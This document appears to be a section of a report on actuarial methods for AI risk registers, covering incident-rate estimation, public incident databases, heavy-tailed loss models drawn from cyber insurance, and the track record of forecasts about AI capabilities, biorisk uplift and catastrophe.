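A short record without incidents also can't show that a disaster is rare. On the earlier scale of tenfold grades, grade 1 covers frequencies from 0.001 to 0.01 a year. A company that has run its agent platform for five years without a takeover can rule out only frequencies above 3/5 = 0.6 a year, which is in grade 3. It would need 300 years without a takeover to justify grade 1 from its own record. One such year from each of 300 similar companies would also be enough, but only if their faults are independent. If they all run on the same model, a defect in that model has had only one year to appear. Grade 1 may still be right for the takeover, but the justification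 has to come from the group average or an engineering analysis.

The upper limit is also a poor estimate. A team that entered 3/n in its risk register would rank its newest products as the most dangerous because they are new. The credibility estimate for the clean product, 1.33, is a better entry, and the team can note the limit of 6 beside it.

The rule of three assumes that the company would have heard about every incident. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of US victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, according to research cited by Mengesha and colleagues. At that reporting rate, no complaints in n cases is consistent with a true incident rate of up to about 60/n.

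### What a public count measures

Companies without enough incidents of their own often turn to public databases for the group average. A database count depends on at least three things: how often harm occurs per use, how much use there is, and how likely an incident is to reach the database. Mengesha and colleagues describe the last of these as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it, and then the database has to find the report and judge it to be in scope. If half of all incidents pass each of these six filters, 1 in 64 reaches the database. If press interest then leads nearly every victim to report, the count nearly doubles even though the amount of harm hasn't changed.

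Abraham and colleagues compared two records of self-driving car incidents in California from January 2019 to February 2025. Companies must report every collision to the state, while the AI Incident Database relies mostly on news stories. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12). The database had no incidents in 54% of the months, while the state had at least one collision in every month. The team also used each source separately to sort the months into phases, such as "rapid expansion". The two sets of phases agreed in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

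Mengesha and colleagues' framework, presented at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to separate harm from exposure. An analyst first writes a question in a fixed form, asking how many events of a defined kind happen per period among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, preferring direct measurements, then combinations of partial sources, then expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range is wider than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate.

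The result is one of four trends, depending on whether exposure and harm per exposure are rising or falling. The trend is "escalating" if both rise and "receding" if both fall. It is "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per exposure falls, and "concentrating" if exposure falls while harm per exposure rises. A simulation draws the four estimates at random from their ranges of uncertainty and gives the probability of each trend, or of no clear trend.

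The main test case is how chatbots respond to US users who talk about suicide or self-harm. From 2024 to 2025, matching entries rose from 2 to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from 8 to 77 in the OECD's incident monitor. The team estimated that such conversations grew from about 4 million to 12 million over the same period, and those with a harmful response from 2.4 million to 4 million. The share with a harmful response therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, so the six- to tenfold rise in reports does not mean that chatbots became six to ten times more dangerous. The simulation gave 59% to "mitigating", 10% to "escalating" and 32% to no clear trend.

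These estimates rest on thin evidence. The shares of bad responses come from OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT on difficult conversations, and the team applied them to all such conversations on every company's chatbot. The true shares may have been much lower in both years. An error in the number of conversations matters less because the team multiplied that number by the share of bad responses to calculate harm, so the error cancels out of the comparison. The simulation doesn't account for this because it draws harm and exposure separately.

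The framework also works less well for deliberate misuse, because attackers do not report their failed attempts, so nobody knows the exposure. Its analysts could not classify the trend for AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms or for deepfake investment scams. In the best available data on the cyberattacks, breaches at large firms fell from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall at large firms probably reflects a change in which organisations contributed data.

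A company can measure exposure better for its own products. Gomes (2026), in *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product*, points out that AI services can break the cost of each prompt into measurable parts, such as the tokens (pieces of text) it uses. A provider can therefore know its exposure almost exactly, which a car insurer rarely does. It still has to choose a unit of exposure. A session might be one question about a recipe or a night of unsupervised work on a client's server, and a company that counts them equally will underestimate the risk of its agents as their tasks get longer.

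Reporting delays are easier to correct. Incidents with self-driving cars took an average of 170 days to reach the AI Incident Database, so the latest months look safer than they were. Insurers have the same problem with late claims, so they add an allowance for losses that have happened but haven't been reported yet. If half of past incidents surfaced within three months, two reported incidents from the last quarter suggest that about four occurred.

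A lower rate of harm per use doesn't necessarily lower an entry's priority. In the chatbot case, total harm still rose because use grew faster than the rate fell.

### When the model has changed

Credibility formulas assume that a product's past rate still holds today. For ChatGPT, Mengesha and colleagues put the share of bad responses in these conversations at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. A record from the first half of 2025 would have been badly out of date by autumn.

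Actuaries can give older data less weight. With a half-life of six months, incidents and sessions from six months ago each count half. The product with nine incidents in a million sessions has an estimate of 5.5 per million if the record is new. If all of it is six months old, the estimate is (2 + 4.5) / (1 + 0.5) = 4.3. If it is two years old, the estimate is 2.4, close to the group average. Abraham and colleagues used a similar discount, with a half-life of 24 months, when they estimated how many people use deepfake tools.

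Discounting older sessions shrinks a record that is already thin. A product with 100,000 sessions a month can't accumulate more than about 920,000 discounted sessions, however long it runs, so the weight on its own record never exceeds 0.48. The loss is greatest for rare harms, which may never appear in a record that effectively covers only the last year or two.

The half-life is also a matter of judgement, and a smooth discount doesn't fit the way models change, because a new version can make a product much better or worse on the day of its release. A company can instead treat each version as a new member of the group and use the earlier versions as its group average. This works well when the new version resembles the old ones, but it fails when the new version can do things they could not, such as sending emails or making payments, because the old record covers no use in which those harms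 could have occurred.

### Which group?

The choice of comparison group often matters more than anything else in the formula. Suppose the product with 500,000 clean sessions is a support assistant that can also change customers' accounts. If the comparison group is chatbots, which have 2 incidents per million sessions, its estimate is 1.33 per million. If the group is agents that act on accounts, which might have 20, its estimate is 13.3 with the same k. The two estimates stay ten times apart however many clean sessions accumulate. After 10 million, they would be 0.18 and 1.8.

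Errors in k affect the estimate much less. Halving k from the assumed 1 million sessions would give an estimate of 1.0, and doubling it would give 1.6. For the product with nine incidents, the estimates would be 6.7 and 4.3, respectively.

Atkinson warns that an industry average can make an estimate worse if it includes companies with different customers and standards. He suggests choosing the comparison group by asking "What estimate would be used if there were no experience data?" This is a good question for AI teams, particularly if they answer it before they look at the product's own record, because a team that picks the group afterwards can get almost any estimate it wants.

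People disagree about which incidents belong in even a well-chosen group. When Mengesha and colleagues had several people judge whether incidents matched a defined type, the judges' agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.56 for injuries involving self-driving cars and 0.68 for chatbots and self-harm.

A team that cannot settle on one group can calculate the estimate for each plausible one. If the entry's priority is the same for every group, the team doesn't need to choose. If the priority changes, the most useful next step is usually to test the product on the tasks that distinguish the groups, which for the support assistant are changes to customers' accounts.

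## What changes when a few losses dwarf the rest?

Credibility formulas estimate how often incidents happen, but expected loss also depends on their average severity. When losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few events account for much of the total, the average from a record can be misleading even if every entry is accurate. Cyberattacks are a well-studied example. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (Malavasi, Peters and colleagues, 2021) lists 719 malicious data breaches with a median loss of $530,000 and a mean loss of $24.9 million, so grading such a breach by the median would understate the average loss by a factor of about 47.

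### The Pareto law

The usual model of a heavy tail is the Pareto law, in which the chance of a loss above x is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α

Here m is the smallest possible loss and α is the tail index, which sets how quickly large losses become rare. Losses above $10 million are 100 times rarer than losses above $1 million when the index is 2, but only ten times rarer when it is 1, so a lower index means a heavier tail. The median loss is m × 2^(1/α), and if the index is above 1, the mean is m × α/(α − 1). The table uses m = $1 million.

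| Tail index | Median loss | Mean loss | Share of events above $100 million | Share of the mean from those events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.4 million | $2 million | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1.5 | $1.6 million | $3 million | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1.1 | $1.9 million | $11 million | 0.6% | 63% |
| 1.02 | $2.0 million | $51 million | 0.9% | 91% |
| 0.7 | $2.7 million | no finite mean | 4% | not defined |

The median hardly changes from row to row, so typical incidents reveal almost nothing about the average.

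Suppose a company has a record of 100 incidents from a source with an index of 1.1 and a true mean loss of $11 million. There is a 53% chance that none of the losses exceeded $100 million, and the average of such a record is usually about $4 million. Half of all possible records have an average below about $5 million. Across all possible records, the averages still have a mean of $11 million, but only because a few records contain an enormous loss and have averages far above that. A severity grade based on the typical case is lower still. If the company expects two incidents a year and uses the median loss of $1.9 million, it estimates $3.8 million a year in losses instead of $22 million.

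### Fitting the tail from data

Statisticians estimate the tail from the largest losses alone, using a method called peaks over threshold:

1. Choose a high level u, such as $1 million, and keep only the losses above it.
2. Subtract u from each of these losses to get the excess y.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the excesses: P(excess > y) = (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ). The number β sets the scale and ξ the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail index is 1/ξ.
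4. Count how many losses exceed u each year, and combine this frequency with the fitted severity, for example by the simulation that produces an exceedance curve.

The method relies on a theorem described in *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024). Under this theorem, as the level rises, the distribution of the excesses over it can converge only to a generalised Pareto distribution. The analyst therefore doesn't need a model of the small losses.

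The hard part is choosing the level. If it is too low, ordinary losses distort the fit. *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2023) includes an extreme case, which sets the level at the smallest loss in a sector and fits a Pareto law to every loss. In the information sector, where the smallest loss was $1, this gave an index of 0.09. That fit implies that about 15% of losses exceed $1 billion, although all 668 losses in the sector total only about $8 billion.

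If the level is too high, too few losses remain above it to estimate the index precisely. The standard error of the index is roughly the index divided by the square root of the number of losses above the level. With 20 losses and a true index of 1.1, the estimate will usually be between 0.6 and 1.6, which is consistent with a mean of under $3 million or with no finite mean. To show that an index of 1.1 is above 1, an analyst needs about 465 losses above the level. If these are the top 5% of all losses, the full record must contain over 9,000 losses.

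In a small record, one loss can determine whether the estimated mean is finite. Take ten losses, in millions of dollars: 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6, 1.9, 2.3, 3, 4.5, 8 and 20. The Hill estimator, the most common formula for the index, divides each loss by the level, averages the logarithms of the results, and takes the reciprocal of that average. With a level of $1 million, it gives an index of 0.98, which implies that the mean is not finite. Without the $20 million loss, it gives 1.24, which implies a mean of $5.1 million.

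Analysts choose the level in several ways. Chen and Wang describe plotting the estimated index for different levels and looking for a range where it stays steady, often using the top 1% to 5% of losses. Malavasi and colleagues take the lowest level at which a statistical test doesn't reject the generalised Pareto fit. Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz (2022), in *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk*, use an algorithm that fits the small and large losses together and finds the level itself. On their data it gave an index of 1.24, while other ways of choosing the level gave between 1.15 and 1.61. Across that range, the average loss above the level varies from 2.6 to 7.7 times the level, so anyone who reports one fitted index should also report the indices from other levels.

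### When there is no average

With an index of 0.7, losses ten times larger are only five times rarer, so each tenfold step up in size adds about twice as much to the average as the step below it. The sum grows without limit, so the distribution has no finite mean, as is the case for any index of 1 or less.

An analyst can still average any real set of losses, but the average keeps rising as the data cover a longer period. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2008) estimates a tail index of 0.7 for thefts of personal records. With that index, the total number of stolen records grows roughly as time to the power 1.4, even if thefts become no more frequent. Over a period ten times as long, the total is about 25 times as large and the average theft about 2.5 times as large. Someone who watched only the average would conclude that security was getting worse.

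Some standard insurance measures also stop working because the average loss in the worst years is infinite, and so is any premium that includes a share of it. Value-at-Risk is still finite.

Pooling can raise the risk even when losses are independent. Suppose 100 companies each face one independent loss with an index of 0.7 and agree to split the total equally. Each company now shares in 100 times as many losses but pays only a hundredth of each, so a single loss has to reach $1 billion to cost it $10 million. Billion-dollar losses are only 25 times rarer than $10 million ones, so a very large bill is about four times as likely as before. With an index of 1.5, billion-dollar losses are 1,000 times rarer, and the same agreement makes a very large bill ten times less likely. Chen and Wang report a stronger result for Pareto losses with an index of 1 or less, where sharing makes a bill above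 any given size at least as likely as it was before.

### Evidence from cyber and operational losses

The most recent evidence comes from *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* (Henderson, Solomko and colleagues, 2026). They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024, found more than 150 events that each hit several companies at once, and measured each event by its number of victims. Their published exponent of 1.74 describes the probability density, so the tail index is one less, 0.74.

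| Source | Data | Tail index | Finite mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | Records stolen in 956 events, 2000–2008 | 0.7 ± 0.1 | No |
| Malavasi and colleagues | 3,792 cyber losses in dollars, 2008–2020 | Mostly below 0.5 | No |
| Dacorogna and colleagues, own algorithm | 60,985 complaints to French police, 2015–2019, of which 2,994 exceed €9,999 | 1.24 (1.21 to 1.26) | Yes |
| Dacorogna and colleagues, maximum likelihood | The same complaints | 1.02 (0.97 to 1.08) | Unclear |
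| Henderson and colleagues | Victims in over 150 events, 2020–2024 | 0.74 | No |

Chen and Wang also cite indices of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses from work by Eling and co-authors, part of which used 1,579 incidents. They cite a 2004 analysis by Moscadelli with indices from 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, which come from errors, fraud and failed systems. Six of the eight business lines in that analysis had an index below 1, though only two were clearly below it.

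Dacorogna and colleagues conclude that cyber losses have a finite mean and are therefore insurable, while Malavasi and colleagues conclude that they mostly do not have a finite mean. Part of the disagreement comes from the data. Dacorogna and colleagues use French complaints, which come mainly from individuals and small firms outside the big cities, and 87% of which are about fraud. Malavasi and colleagues use a database of company losses collected from news reports and regulators, which probably miss most small losses.

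The estimation method matters at least as much. On the same French complaints, the algorithm implies an average of about €52,000 for losses above the level, compared with about €490,000 under maximum likelihood. The authors prefer their algorithm because it follows the largest losses more closely. That is reasonable, but the algorithm's narrow interval of 1.21 to 1.26 doesn't include the uncertainty about which method to use.

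Peters and colleagues show that estimates from the commercial database depend heavily on a few entries. They argue that reported losses of $1 billion or more are often rounded, and that companies may never pay them in full. When they left out the few largest losses, the estimated mean loss went from infinite to finite in two of the five biggest sectors. The insurance premiums they calculated fell by up to 86% in finance and up to 99.6% in public administration. Removing the largest losses corrects the estimate if those figures are wrong but discards the best evidence about the tail if they are right, and nobody can tell which from the database alone.

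Some of these studies count stolen records or victims instead of money, which can exaggerate the tail. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019), in *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond*, cite an estimate that the cost of a breach grows as the number of records raised to the power 0.76. A tail index of 0.7 for records would then be 0.7 / 0.76 = 0.92 for money, still below 1. But the estimate comes from breaches of moderate size, so it may not hold for the largest.

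The evidence puts the index of cyber losses close to 1 or below it, and no dataset settles which side of 1 it is on. This uncertainty has large consequences. Henderson and colleagues assign a loss of $2 billion to the 2023 MOVEit data theft and estimate that an event of that size happens about every 4 years, one ten times larger every 28 years, one 100 times larger every 206 years and one 1,000 times larger every 906 years. Multiplying each loss by its frequency gives roughly $0.5 billion, $0.7 billion, $1 billion and $2.2 billion a year, so the largest contributions come from events that nobody has ever seen.

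Those return periods are also very uncertain. The 206-year estimate has a standard deviation of 621 years, and two alternatives with lighter tails fitted the data slightly better, though not significantly. Henderson and colleagues kept the pure power law because they wanted a worst case. Wheatley and colleagues faced a similar problem when they forecast how many personal records hackers would steal in the United States in the second half of 2018. Their median was 0.5 billion, with a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. The outcome was near the median, as usually happens with a heavy tail, so it is weak evidence of whether the 5% was right.

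### What carries over to AI

Analysts cannot fit an index for AI incidents in the same way, because public databases rarely give their cost in money. Evidence from cyber incidents is the best substitute for harms that AI agents cause through ordinary computer systems, such as data leaks, outages and theft. A sensible range to test for these harms is an index between about 0.7 and 1.3. Wrong refunds probably have a lighter tail, since the purchase price limits most of them. For misuse that could kill many people, pandemic deaths are a closer comparison, and Chen and Wang cite an index below 1 for them.

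Borrowing an index also assumes that the shape of the tail stays the same over time. Maillart and Sornette found that thefts became far more frequent between 2000 and 2006 while the distribution of their sizes stayed the same. Dacorogna and colleagues found no clear trend in large losses from 2015 to 2019. But Wheatley and colleagues found that hacking breaches were becoming both more frequent and larger, though they cite another team that found no such change in breaches generally. AI could plausibly alter the tail too, for example by letting one attacker work on thousands of targets at once.

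*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) recommends scenario analysis alongside historical losses, because estimates based on past losses are backward-looking. Malavasi and colleagues note that the Basel II rules required banks' own models of operational risk to combine internal losses, losses at other firms, scenarios, and the state of the business and its controls. An AI company could do the same, using incidents elsewhere and its own test results in place of a long loss history.

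### Weitzman's argument

Someone with few data doesn't know the tail index, and this uncertainty can matter more than the best estimate. Suppose an analyst gives a 90% chance to an index of 1.5 and a 10% chance to an index of 1.02, with a minimum loss of $1 million. The expected loss per event is

0.9 × $3 million + 0.1 × $51 million = $7.8 million

so the less likely index supplies about two thirds of it. If the analyst gives even a 1% chance to an index of 0.7, the expected loss is infinite.

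The economist Martin Weitzman made a similar argument about climate change in 2009. Scientists have to estimate the spread of possible warming from limited data. Averaging over all the spreads that fit those data turns a thin-tailed bell curve into a distribution with a power-law tail, and more data shrink this tail but never remove it. Weitzman also assumed that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as people approach ruin. The expected harm is then infinite, and society should pay almost anything to reduce the risk.

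William Nordhaus replied that Weitzman's result depends on special assumptions, particularly that the value of consumption is unlimited near zero. Robert Pindyck pointed out that with a limit on that value the expected harm is finite, and that a thin-tailed risk can sometimes justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one. Weitzman accepted that a limit makes the expected harm finite, but its size then depends heavily on where the limit is.

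The same objection applies to money, since nobody can lose more than exists. Chen and Wang agree that financial losses are bounded, but they defend infinite-mean models because these often fit the data better. They also warn that adding a bound can give varying or misleading results. The next table shows the average loss when the minimum is $1 million and no loss can exceed a cap.

| Cap on each loss | Index 1.5 | Index 1.1 | Index 0.7 |
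|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $2.8 million | $4.7 million | $11 million |
| $1 billion | $2.9 million | $6.0 million | $24 million |
| $10 billion | $3.0 million | $7.0 million | $50 million |
| $100 billion | $3.0 million | $7.8 million | $103 million |

With a tail index of 1.5, the cap hardly affects the average loss. With an index of 0.7, the average roughly doubles with every tenfold rise in the cap, so the estimate depends largely on which cap the analyst chooses. Capping losses therefore makes the average finite but leaves Weitzman's practical point mostly intact for the heaviest tails. The analyst should have a reason for the cap, such as the value of all the accounts an agent can reach.

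Companies can also lower the cap. Wheatley and colleagues note that the largest possible data breach is limited by the largest existing store of data, so splitting up that store or restricting what one agent can reach cuts off part of the tail. In the table, lowering the cap from $10 billion to $100 million reduces the average by 78% for an index of 0.7, but by only 6% for an index of 1.5. Halving the number of incidents saves 50% in both cases, so it is the better safeguard only for the lighter tail.

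An insurance limit, by contrast, only changes who pays. Peters, Byrnes and Shevchenko (2010), in *Impact of Insurance for Operational Risk*, describe a bank that loses $6 million, $10 million, $8 million, $2 million and $5 million in one year. With a limit of $7 million per loss, the insurer pays $27 million and the bank $4 million. With a limit of $25 million per year, the insurer pays $25 million and the bank $6 million. Either limit makes the insurer's average payment finite whatever the tail index, but if the losses have no finite mean, neither does the part the bank keeps. Bankruptcy similarly limits what a company pays, leaving the excess with its customers and other victims. A risk register that caps severity at the company's own assets omits that excess.

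### The open-ended top grade

Severity scales usually end with a grade that has no upper limit, such as "above $10 million" in the earlier near-miss example. For a Pareto loss with index α, the average loss above any level is that level times α/(α − 1). If α is 1.1, losses in this grade average $110 million, so a register that uses $10 million for the grade understates their average by a factor of 11. If α is 1 or less, they have no finite average. The same grade also covers a risk that could never cost more than $15 million.

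Raising the floor of the top grade doesn't solve the problem. If the grade starts at $100 million, its average loss becomes $1.1 billion, which is still eleven times the floor. Adding grades helps somewhat, but with an index of 1.1 and a minimum loss of $1 million, half of the expected loss still comes from events above $1 billion.

An open top grade can also reverse a ranking. In the expert survey by Saeri and colleagues, the chance of catastrophe was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information, and the earlier calculation assumed that every catastrophe costs $1 trillion. If losses from a catastrophe instead start at $100 billion and are capped at $10 trillion, with an index of 1.5 for dangerous capabilities and 0.7 for false information, the average catastrophe costs $280 billion for dangerous capabilities and about $1.1 trillion for false information. False information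 then ranks first, with an expected loss of $140 billion against $60 billion for dangerous capabilities. These indices are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the difference between them would not have shown up in the survey's grades.

For entries in the top grade, a risk register should therefore include a monetary estimate of the loss, the largest plausible loss, and the reason for that limit. It should also show the expected loss under at least two tail indices. If the entry's rank depends on the index, reducing the largest possible loss is often more useful than estimating the index from a short record.

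## How accurate have likelihood estimates for AI risks been?

When incident records are too short to give a frequency, organisations have to ask people to estimate one. Since 2022, several studies have collected forecasts about AI from experts and skilled forecasters, and some of these forecasts can now be checked. They concern steps that would come before a large AI catastrophe, mainly what AI systems can do and whether they help people with dangerous tasks. Forecasts of the catastrophe itself cannot be checked yet.

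### Forecasts of what AI can do

The largest test is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies forecasting methods, ran in 2022. It asked 169 people 172 questions about threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the rest were mostly experts in one of the subjects. They argued over their reasons in teams and could revise their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions with known outcomes, including four about AI test results:

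| AI result | Chance superforecasters gave it | Chance domain experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
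| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

One result that forecasters gave a 9% chance would be weak evidence of poor forecasting, since unlikely things sometimes happen. The four results together are stronger evidence, though they aren't independent, because all reflect the same rapid progress in language models. The chance of all four happening can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so the superforecasters' estimates implied at most a 2.3% chance of all four, and the experts' estimates at most 8.6%.

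The same superforecasters and experts were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Adjusting these forecasts on the assumption that technology moves faster than people think would have made them worse.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, which is the most useful result for a risk team. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend, and even the median did not clearly beat the trend rule. These rules scored well partly because many questions were about improbable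 events that did not occur, so their scores are weak evidence about how to estimate rare disasters.

Newer forecasts of AI capabilities have also been too low. In August and September 2025, 277 experts forecast AI's progress on the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous problems in mathematics, for *Wave 2* (2025) of LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts. They gave AI a 10% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the problems by 2027, and a 20% chance by 2030. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). Some forecasters had chosen low numbers because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award, so part of the error may come from how they read the question.

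In spring 2026, the same panel made a year-end forecast that AI nearly reached within weeks. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of software task that AI can complete 80% of the time, counted in hours of a human expert's work. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours. People who work closely with these measurements have also underestimated progress. A METR researcher made forecasts for the year on 14 January and a month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), called those on software engineering "much too conservative".

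People are more likely to write about forecasts that failed dramatically, so these cases may overstate how often capability forecasts are too low. Still, all of these forecasts were too low, and some came from the people best placed to know.

### From capability to harm

A likelihood in a risk register often combines several estimates. For a harm that depends on a new AI capability, the simplest chain is

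P(harm) = P(capability) × P(harm given capability)

with a second term for harm that could happen without the capability. Two studies of biological risk tested different links of this chain.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five expert teams on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. The full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, reports that OpenAI's o3 had already passed it in April 2025.

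An error in the first link can make the total badly wrong even if the rest of the chain is right. Suppose an expert gives a 10% chance that AI will reach the level in time, and thinks the yearly risk is 1.5% if it does and 0.17% if it doesn't. The combined estimate is

0.1 × 1.5% + 0.9 × 0.17% = 0.3%

Once AI has reached the level, the same expert's own numbers imply 1.5%, five times as much.

The second study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compared forecasts with the results of a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site. Over eight weeks, 153 novices tried laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, with all the materials but minimal instructions. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from summer 2025, some with their biosecurity safeguards removed. Before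 the results were known, 77 forecasters estimated how many novices in each group would complete all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus.

| | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Median of 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Median of 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

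The forecasters expected the models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant difference. The virologists, who knew most about the work, made the least accurate forecasts, although the groups were small and the differences between them are noisy.

About five people succeeded in the internet-only group and about four in the group with language models. With so few successes, the true rate for the group with language models could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 13%, so the 27% forecast was much too high. The plausible range for the internet-only group is roughly 2% to 15%, so the 12% forecast for that group could still have been about right.

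In April 2025 a language model matched expert virologists on a written test, but a few months later such models gave novices no measurable help with lab work. Forecasters had expected AI to pass the test later than it did, and they had overestimated how much language models would help novices.

No single correction can fix both errors. Suppose a company's estimates of whether a capability will exist tend to be four times too low, and its estimates of what will happen once it does tend to be four times too high. Suppose also that the first risk in its register depends on a capability that may never exist, and the second on one that already exists.

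| Entry | Company's estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability may arrive | 10% × 20% = 2% | 40% × 5% = 2% |
| Capability already exists | 100% × 20% = 20% | 100% × 5% = 5% |

The first estimate was right by luck, and the second was four times too high. If the company had heard only that people underestimate AI and had doubled every likelihood, it would have made both estimates less accurate. The company can correct each link only if the register records the links separately.

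The evidence for the second error comes from one trial of models that are now more than a year old. The forecasters expected a repeat of the trial to show a 7% success rate with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. Those forecasts depend partly on how fast the models improve, so the forecasters could have repeated the first error.

An outbreak also depends on more than novices' laboratory skill. When Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to imagine a trial where language models raised success from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of outbreak risk rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold increase in the success rate roughly doubled the estimated risk, presumably because someone also has to want to cause an outbreak, make a dangerous pathogen and release it. After the forecasters had seen the real results, 26 of the 65 who answered again lowered their estimates of outbreak risk, 30 left them unchanged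 and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

The starting figure of 0.3% is surprisingly low. These forecasters answered after o3 had matched the expert virologists, and the earlier survey implied that the risk would then be about 1.5%. The second survey also used a slightly wider definition that included outbreaks costing $1 trillion, which should have raised the estimate. Different people answered the two surveys, so it is unclear whether the second group would have disagreed with the 1.5% or did not know that AI had met the condition. A conditional forecast is of little use unless someone checks whether its condition has been met and updates the register.

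Risk estimates also depend on how well safeguards work. In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly epidemic risk at 1.25% if AI let half of non-experts make a live influenza virus. With protection against jailbreaks, and a legal duty on companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, the estimate fell to 0.4%, implying that these measures would remove about nine tenths of the added risk. No trial has tested that estimate. If experts overestimate how much safeguards help in practice, as they did with how much language models help, the remaining risk would be higher.

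### Catastrophe estimates a thousandfold apart

Forecasts of AI catastrophe differ much more than forecasts of capabilities. The highest estimate in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues was a 21.5% chance of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. Hadshar and the institute report that in the 2022 tournament, the median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 was 0.35% among AI experts and 0.01% among superforecasters.

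Part of the gap comes from how each study defined a catastrophe. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill more than 10% of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years. In the Delphi study, a million deaths or a $100 billion loss was enough. The full severity scale, which MIT FutureTech has put online, also counts a total surveillance state or "authoritarian lock-in" as catastrophic. Experts were instructed to use the highest grade that any type of harm reached.

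The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, from May and June 2026, found that the median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert put a quarter of that chance before the end of 2031 or so, which makes about 16% for the next five years. For a narrower definition, a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people by 2030, the same experts' median was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

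The question *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* on Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, used a lower financial threshold, and 136 forecasters put the chance of such an event at 80%.

| Group | What counts as the event | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, from AI malfunction | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | By 2031 | About 16% |
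| Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, a $100 billion loss, or comparable social harm, for each risk | 2025 to 2030 | 10% or more for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 | 0.08% to 1% |
| Hadshar, 2022 AI experts | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 | 0.35% |
| Hadshar, 2022 superforecasters | Over 10% of people die within five years | By 2030 | 0.01% |

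Among the 2026 experts, the wider definition raised the estimate by a factor of 16 to 190, depending on how fast AI progresses. Definitions alone can therefore produce a gap within one group as large as the 61-fold gap between the highest Delphi figure and the tournament experts' 0.35%. They are less likely to explain the gap of more than 2,000-fold between the same Delphi figure and the superforecasters' 0.01%.

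The comparison is imperfect because the 2026 experts were judging an event with only 50 deaths, while the Delphi threshold was a million. Yet the Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance to catastrophe from a single risk, more than the 2026 experts gave to a much smaller death toll from AI in general. The Delphi experts were considerably more pessimistic, unless they were mostly thinking of financial loss or social harm, which can't be determined from the published figures.

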